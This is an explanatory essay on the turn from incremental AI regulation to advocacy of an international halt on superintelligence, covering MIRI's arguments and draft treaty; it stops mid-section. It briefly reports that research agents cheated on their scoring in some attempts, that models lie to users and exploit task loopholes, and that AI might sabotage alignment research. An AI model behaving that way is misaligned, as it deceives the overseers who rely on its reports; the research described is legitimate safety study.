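# The turn from incremental AI regulation to advocacy of an international halt on superintelligence

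## Terms, early calls for a stop, and the retreat of governments from AI safety rules

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI substantially more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build it, and some researchers believe that doing so with anything like present methods would kill everyone. People who take that danger seriously disagree about what to ask of governments. Some want to add national rules step by step, such as safety tests, audits and liability for harm. In 2024 and 2025, a number of researchers and campaigners lost hope in such rules and called for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Some critics share their fear but want to keep working on ordinary regulation. Others think a ban is mistaken, harmful or unrealistic.

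Much of the campaigning comes from three non-profits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, worked on technical AI safety for two decades and now argues for a halt. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which The Decoder described as concerned with fundamental threats to human existence, is best known for its open letters. ControlAI focuses mainly on British politicians. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties support its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*.

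### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The case for a stop depends heavily on the claim that nobody knows how to do this for a system smarter than its makers. Developers concede part of this claim. The LabourList article quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this needs more technical work.

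Drafters of AI rules cannot easily measure how close a model is to superintelligence, so they often use training compute instead, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, in the text at GovInfo, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for models. Regulators can estimate training compute from chips and running time before a model exists, but the measure is rough because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

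Incremental regulation means national or regional rules, added one at a time, that allow frontier development to continue. Biden's executive order on AI, for example, required a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on its training, security and safety tests, but did not limit how large a model the company could train.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, through coordination among companies or states, without banning its end point. OpenAI once suggested a version of this, in which the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used to create new models grows. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes that statement.

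A halt stops the activities that advance AI towards superintelligence, including large training runs and some research, and binds all relevant countries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, proposed one in TIME in March 2023. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no end date and no exception for governments or militaries.

A conditional prohibition bans the development of superintelligence until stated conditions are met. The best-known example is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A conditional prohibition names the forbidden end point and the terms for lifting the ban, but it need not specify which current activities must stop.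 Unlike a halt, it could therefore let a company keep training larger models as long as nobody judged the result to be superintelligent.

### Calls for a stop in 2023

FLI's letter appeared in March 2023, within weeks of the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* put the number of signatures at launch above 1,100, and the total later reached 31,810. Signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

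During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile help policymakers create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, certify systems and establish liability for harm. Nearly all of these policy measures are incremental regulation. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that the Future of Life Institute did not seek a ban on AI research in general or on products already in the market. The most famous call to stop AI was therefore a call for a short pause to support regulation, which is closer to pacing than to a halt.

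No leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter contained no method for verifying a pause, which would have been a serious gap had anyone tried to carry one out. Its regulatory proposals fared better. Seven months after the letter, Biden's order required companies to report large training runs and the location and size of large computing clusters, much as the signatories had asked. It is hard to say whether the letter influenced the order.

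Yudkowsky had refused to sign. He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he argued in TIME that the signatories had understated the problem. The danger, he argued, begins when AI becomes smarter than humans, and a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. A superhuman system that did not care about people would most likely kill them all. He thought developers might in principle be able to make such a system care, but that nobody knew how. They also could not fail, learn and try again, as engineers usually do, because the first failure would leave no survivors. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman systems safe could easily take half that long.

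If all of these claims are right, a six-month pause is plainly useless. The argument depends mostly on the claim that an uncaring superhuman system would kill everyone, which the essay supports largely with analogies, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program. MIRI has since argued for this claim at much greater length.

He concluded from these premises that governments should shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the compute allowed for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. He also wanted multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. In the passage that drew most attention, he wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers among them should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent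 large training runs.

Many readers took this as a proposal for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky wrote in notes added days later that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target state threatened nuclear retaliation. He granted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal, and none did. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reported that the essay had come up at a White House press briefing. Another objected that a prominent member of the community was now asking governments to commit to pre-emptive attacks, even on nuclear powers. This objection has persisted because any proposal for a halt has to address what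 happens if a state refuses.

The third proposal of 2023 was a draft treaty, which Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote in November while at the AI company Conjecture. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, states would have to regulate developers, for instance by requiring information security, risk assessments and third-party audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, they would have to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems by both civilians and soldiers. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the compute they needed. The parties would review the thresholds at least once a year, expecting to lower them as algorithms improved.

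That ceiling was a hundredth of the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden's order had set for American companies only weeks earlier. The draft also set a lower bar for superintelligence than the definition above, counting any AI that exceeded human performance in "most or all domains". A ban with that wording would apply sooner than one that required a system to be substantially better than humans at essentially everything.

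Miotti's draft treaty combines regulation in the middle band with a halt above it, two kinds of policy that others kept apart. An international agency could end the halt by lifting the upper threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The draft is much less detailed on enforcement. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and test emergency plans for stopping a training run. The draft leaves the hard parts, which are the agency itself and the right of independent evaluators to investigate inside a country's borders, for states to negotiate in good faith after signing. No state took up the draft.

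### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

MIRI announced its change of strategy in January 2024, before any of the government reversals described below, so its turn to advocating a halt was not a response to governments abandoning milder rules. The reversals did weaken the objection to a halt that ordinary regulation was on its way.

The first came in California, where Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to file their safety plans with the state attorney general, face liability for harm, and keep the ability to switch their models off. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September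 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would hold a large model to stringent standards even for basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, insisted that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

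The veto stopped a set of new duties from taking effect but left existing law unchanged. California enacted a narrower law on frontier models a year later. The objection about the trigger also applies to any scheme that sets its threshold at a number of computing operations, including Miotti's compute cap.

The revocation of Biden's order was a real legal change. President Trump signed the revocation on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had told the Secretary of Commerce to collect several things from companies training models above the 10^26 line, or above 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data:

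- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them;
- who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how securely;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, covering biological weapons, cyberattack and self-replication among other things.

Biden's AI order had required owners of large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. Its revocation removed the basis for these requirements. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked the order, contains no argument about AI. The complaints in its opening section are about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and Biden's AI order appears far down a long list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West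 Bank. Officials also had to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders and rescind or replace them where appropriate.

Revoking the order removed less than campaigners sometimes imply. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. The reporting duties were an exception, but they gave no official the power to refuse a training run. The government did lose a source of information about frontier models.

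The Paris summit, the third in a series of international meetings on AI, followed three weeks later. The first, held in Britain in 2023, had "safety" in its title. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the delegates on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and asked for international rules that foster the technology rather than strangle it. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted his remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, recorded his qualification that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

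Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). The United Kingdom did not sign either, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The statement was not binding, so the refusals did not change any country's law. They still mattered to anyone hoping for a treaty, because two governments that had led earlier safety diplomacy would not sign even a nonbinding declaration.

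On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech. The institute had no statutory powers before the change and gained none. It continued to test models, but its tone and, to some extent, its research agenda changed.

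Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 the Labour government had not introduced a bill, which the LabourList article attributed to competing priorities. The government's September 2026 AI update still did not list one.

The effort in Washington to restrain AI regulation then turned to state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and it never became law. The margin is evidence against the view that American politics had turned against AI rules in general.

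President Trump then pursued a similar aim by executive order in December 2025. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify those that a federal task force should take up (Federal Register, 2025). The list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. This criterion matters for safety policy because incremental rules mainly require frontier developers to disclose information. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the state laws stayed in force, but under the threat of a challenge.

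In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a unified national approach to AI, as the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. In June Trump signed an order that restored a little federal oversight of frontier models. It encourages companies to give the government access to them 30 days before release, but this is voluntary, and the order forbids federal agencies to require a licence or prior clearance for AI products. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, which the administration dropped after the industry complained, according to Defense One (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's order.

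## MIRI's case that only an international halt is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. MIRI (2024) recounts this history and the disappointments that followed in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Nate Soares, who then ran the organisation, wrote in December 2020 that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

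Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in January 2024 that the organization would try to raise the chance that major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain the danger to a wide audience. The halt would last until human understanding of such systems had changed drastically and their makers could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI would continue its technical research at a lower priority.

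Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it had gained some hope in governments. Some of its staff were more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be, and now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying system with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's TIME essay had been received better than MIRI expected, and the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken publicly about the danger. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday was.

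MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described the new hope only as hope "relatively speaking", and Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan he knew of looked worse. His colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the update. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at the AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years, and she wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, especially where it could support safety standards. MIRI still soon put its official aim more bluntly. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated it as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development and wrote that nothing less would prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity.

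### What the retreat of governments explains

MIRI began advocating a halt before Newsom's veto and Trump's revocation of the Biden order, partly because it hoped governments had begun to pay attention. Those reversals undercut that hope, which was one of the two reasons Bourgon gave. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They proposed one anyway because they were still pessimistic about alignment.

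Some other campaigners write more about government failure. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause, complains in *Building the Pause Button* that the AI safety summits have not led to meaningful regulation. But it mainly argues that no country is likely to pause alone, because a country that slows down falls behind economically and geopolitically, while the harm from neglecting safety falls on everyone. Those incentives would be the same under a friendlier American government. Similarly, a 2026 call for a treaty in the magazine *Persuasion* dismissed pre-deployment evaluations and export controls. It said they "fall far short" of a threat from systems able to overpower national security institutions, an objection that better enforcement would not answer.

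*The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, more clearly expresses alarm at American policy. It connects Trump's plan with the danger of an unregulated arms race and relays proposals to confine risky frontier research to isolated facilities, like the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. These proposals would impose strict containment but fall short of a halt.

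*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a widespread belief that both treaties and national rules on AI are impossible. The post calls this view US-centric and points out that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all passed laws governing AI within three years. This is a good reply to defeatism, although a law can govern AI without addressing superintelligence.

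It is hard to find a leading advocate of a halt who gives the retreat of governments as the reason for changing their mind.

### The 2025 report and the book

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher wrote it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole.

In the scenario they favour, Off Switch and Halt, states build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. They later use these to impose a moratorium that might last decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to take control of AI development everywhere else. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies developing AI and governments intervening little. Under Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI weak by threatening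 to interfere with each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rated how much of each major risk the four scenarios involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in of a bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

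These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. They also seem to assume that the halt works. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the table does not account for the risk that an attempt fails and leaves the world in one of the other three scenarios.

The table also has no scenario in which private companies develop AI under strict national regulation, with licences and compulsory tests. This gap matters more than the first for a comparison with incremental regulation. Without such a scenario, the table cannot show that strict national regulation would fail, so MIRI has to argue for that separately.

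Barnett and Scher accepted that there was too little consensus for a halt and in practice asked only that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Building an off switch would not oblige anyone to use it, and they hoped that people who worry more about terrorism than about misaligned AI would also support building one. MIRI's January 2024 update had proposed the same fallback.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 13*, they write that the only real path forward is a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". They accept in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that laws that are easier to pass could serve as stepping stones, but consider them less directly useful. MIRI's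 governance team drafted the treaty they link to.

### Five claims

MIRI does not set out its argument against relying on national rules as a list, but its publications of 2024 and 2025 contain five claims that together make the case:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.
2. One country that stopped alone would gain little time.
3. No regulator knows what safety standard would be enough.
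4. Nobody can reliably predict, before training a system, whether it will be dangerous.
5. Delay makes a later halt harder.

The two claims about geography are reasons for acting internationally. The claims about standards and prediction are reasons for stopping development instead of regulating it. The claim about delay is a reason to act before everyone is persuaded. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a person who thinks regulators could write an adequate standard but that the danger crosses borders should want an international regulator rather than a halt.

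### Danger from anywhere

Scher and colleagues think that a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly wipe out humanity, either deliberately, to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing unrelated goals. This danger does not depend on where the system is built, so American rules, however strict, would not protect Americans from a system that a Chinese company trained.

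Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that any government that understood the threat would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, because a state gains nothing from building a superintelligence it cannot control. They note that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die.

This argument depends on the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power, and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try. They reply that the real odds are nothing like that. But most experts MIRI cites give odds much closer to this gamble than to certain death. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They also cite a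 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent.

Scher and colleagues answer that a 10 per cent risk is already intolerable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. I think most people would agree that this justifies a treaty, but it does not make the treaty self-enforcing. A leader who believes in a 10 per cent risk may want everyone to stop and still be tempted to cheat, particularly if he suspects his rivals are cheating. The claim that states would comply sincerely depends on their governments being much closer to the certainty of Yudkowsky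 and Soares, which few governments share.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes even that such odds are intolerable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", namely ordinary ageing and death. Many of his models, which count only the interests of existing people, favour accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. MIRI disagrees partly because it also counts the loss of humanity's whole future. It does not want to forgo superintelligence for ever, which Bourgon wrote would be an "enormous tragedy".

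### The length of the American lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted frontier development, this "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They base these figures on 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, and the gap may have changed since.

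Estimates vary even among people sympathetic to a slowdown. An informal estimate in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten puts China about a year behind. The extra six months matter less than the comment's claim that China has chosen to follow quickly, replicating American advances and hoping to gain an advantage by spreading AI through the rest of its economy faster.

If that is right, six months is only the time Chinese companies would need to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. Going beyond that point without anyone to copy could take them much longer. Scher and colleagues concede part of this, saying it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. An American halt might therefore delay superintelligence by considerably more than six months. It might also persuade Chinese companies to stop following and try to lead, which would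 shorten the delay.

Barnett and Scher think even a short lead could be useful, because the United States could halt first and use the time to negotiate an international halt. The sacrifice would be credible evidence that it took the danger seriously. But they worry that a small lead would not leave enough time, in which case China would have to pause at the same time. They also regard a national halt as unstable, because other countries would eventually advance. MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe may take decades, far longer than any plausible estimate of the American lead.

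The same reasoning counts against the main rival strategy, in which American companies race ahead and then use their lead to make the technology safe. A speaker presenting MIRI's draft treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* said that beating China gains only a couple of months. If six months is too short for a national halt to achieve much, it is also too short for the winner of a race to solve alignment without rushing.

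ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* supports unilateral bans on superintelligence, because a country loses nothing by forgoing a system that it could not control. It opposes a unilateral ban on data centres, which it calls unilateral disarmament, because data centres have many other uses and rivals would keep theirs. On this view, a national ban on superintelligence can be worthwhile for the country that passes it, but it cannot prevent superintelligence while adversaries remain free to build it.

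### What standard would be enough?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody could set the pass mark that a licence or safety test for superintelligence would need, because nobody knows how to align such a system, "including regulators or an international standards body". Training automatically sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and developers cannot read a system's goals from those weights or adjust them by hand to give it new goals. Developers have not solved easier problems either. People can still get frontier models to produce forbidden outputs, and the models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks.

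Thiergart's dissent suggests that one response is to develop the standards. She called for work on how to regulate scientifically with metrics, and thought that organisations outside the AI companies should do it. A commenter on MIRI's update also doubted that the lack of progress proved much, estimating that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem and that many of them shared the same assumptions.

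MIRI's claim also creates a difficulty for MIRI, because a regulator who cannot recognise a safe superintelligence cannot tell when to end a halt. Bourgon admitted in a footnote that regulators may struggle to determine when it is safe to move forward, and he mentioned Soares's alternative proposal that researchers first try to enhance human intelligence or emulate human brains on computers. A halt still has a purpose, since waiting is safer than building while the standard is unknown, but it postpones the question of standards without answering it.

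The most serious challenge is that AI might be able to do the alignment research. If many copies of a capable system worked on it, decades of progress might take months, and a short pause could be enough. Anthropic has made this a focus of its alignment work. Scher and colleagues granted in 2025 that such a plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they thought nobody should be confident of it. Early AGIs may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need automated researchers that were already aligned, or a way to get useful work from misaligned ones.

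*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives some experimental evidence. The team built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. (Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellows programme.) The team gave the agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's false belief), power seeking, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, saw its score and tried again.

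The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered. On each benchmark the researchers calculated

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

and then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them, so an agent could not win by excelling at a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

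The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly survived open-ended audits in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The agents also beat 28 human researchers who had published on the relevant failures, typically within a working day, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

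The comparison with humans is limited because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. The agents also did not eliminate the failures. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

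A smaller study in the same paper comes closer to the companies' plan to use today's model to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. But the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a common index, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for this kind of audit, whereas in the main experiment the audit had served as an independent check.

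Chen and colleagues did not test whether agents can do research that lacks a reliable score, or whether the agents' fixes survive heavy further training on other tasks. They also note that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they are new or too rare in weaker models. The monitoring system caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

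In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) explain why the missing score matters. They argue that even an AI that does not sabotage its research would have to do many tasks whose answers neither people nor other AIs can reliably judge, and its work could contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was aligned. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks avoid the problem.

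I think the experiment is real evidence that AI can speed up a large and useful part of alignment work. That weakens any claim that progress must continue at the pace of human researchers. It weakens the claim about regulators much less, because people had to choose what to measure before the agents could improve on it, and the agents did not find out what standard would be enough for a superintelligence.

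One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update worried that if MIRI staked everything on alignment being hard and apparent progress followed, it would lose its credibility even if the progress were illusory. Someone apparently from MIRI stood by the premise in a reply, adding that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

### Predicting danger before training

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that ordinary regulation could cope with uncertainty by testing each new model and stopping when something looks dangerous, because engineers cannot predict a new system's specific capabilities before running it and the critical thresholds are unknown. They compare human brains with chimpanzee brains, which are about a quarter of the size but otherwise very similar. From the brains alone, an observer would have struggled to tell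 which species would walk on the moon. The analogy shows that a smooth increase in capability can have abrupt consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether AI has such a threshold, and the analogy cannot establish that it does.

They worry most about systems able to automate all of AI research, because development might then run out of control inside one company before any regulator noticed. Scher and colleagues add a practical reason to stop before training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can monitor. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who might run it, which requires much more intrusive measures.

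A critic can fairly say that MIRI overstates the unpredictability, since its own case for haste relies on steady trends, such as the fall in computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Regulators could use the same trends to decide when to inspect models more closely, and could test each model repeatedly during training. MIRI would answer that knowing the rate of progress is different from knowing which level is dangerous. This seems right to me, but it supports a cautious limit with a wide margin more directly than it supports stopping now. How wide the margin should be depends on how bad an overshoot would be, and therefore on the claim that misaligned superintelligence kills everyone.

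Some people expect a lesser disaster to frighten governments into acting in time. Barnett and Scher take such "warning shots" seriously and list possible examples, including an AI that slowly accumulates resources or one that tries something hostile and fails. They also note that different people find different evidence convincing. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any survivable accident would almost have to come from a much less capable system, because a real superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. The public probably would not blame superintelligence for such an accident.

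*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion after considering AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to the post, it is quite plausible that no event will produce an adequate response. This is a reason not to wait for one. It also suggests that advocates may find it hard to persuade governments to accept a halt through argument, since even a disaster might not be enough.

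### What waiting would cost

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in five years. A government trying to stop anyone from building it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those or that it would be right to try.

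Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A similar discovery during negotiations could make a limit obsolete before anyone signed it. This is why MIRI wants to restrict some research as well as large training runs. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the same reason, saying that more breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and states that come to see AI as strategically vital may build secret facilities.

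These are good reasons to think that a halt gets technically harder with time, but it may also get politically easier. MIRI says repeatedly that the will for a halt does not yet exist and hopes that understanding of the danger will spread. If it does, a treaty that is impossible this year might be possible in three years, though harder to verify. Delay would also give engineers time to build better ways of checking how people use chips. Whether delay makes a halt harder overall is an empirical question, and MIRI's trend in computation covers only what makes it harder.

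MIRI proposes starting with the parts that need less agreement. Scher and colleagues propose stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency and work up to the full agreement, while Barnett and Scher want governments to build the off switch before they agree on when to use it. Biden's order had already begun to require American companies to take several of the early steps, such as reporting on AI development and locating large clusters of chips. MIRI values these steps as preparation for a halt, but supporters of incremental regulation could back them without wanting one.

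## What MIRI's draft agreement would ban, monitor and enforce

The agreement those early steps might lead to has fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, with notes on the reasons for each article and its precedents in arms control. They describe their numerical limits as best guesses and expect governments to negotiate their own text, perhaps as several treaties. The draft is still far more specific than Miotti's 2023 treaty, so critics of a halt can object to particular provisions.

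### The duty, and who would run the agreement

Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and each must prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. The article also covers activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce one. Parties must also help each other discourage such work in countries outside the agreement, or at least not obstruct those efforts. Scher and colleagues modelled the article on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but made the duty stronger because they think nobody would survive even one superintelligence, whereas the NPT has remained in force after several countries acquired nuclear weapons.

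The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a finished system for that. The draft therefore includes a presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the draft's limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors would then only have to prove how much computation the developer used.

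The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, which other powers might join later. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical staff, called the Coalition Technical Body. In an emergency, the body's Director-General could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

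The version of the treaty in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a fifteen-member council instead. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries, and most decisions need only a majority. The two-member council better reflects who leads in AI, and it could act faster. But under it, every other country would take on heavy duties without a vote and could not block amendments, which take effect as soon as the council agrees on them.

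The consensus rule also lets either member block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Such inspections need the council's consent, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so China could not obtain an inspection of an American site if Washington objected. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which, under the draft, are expected to check compliance independently.

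### The limits on training

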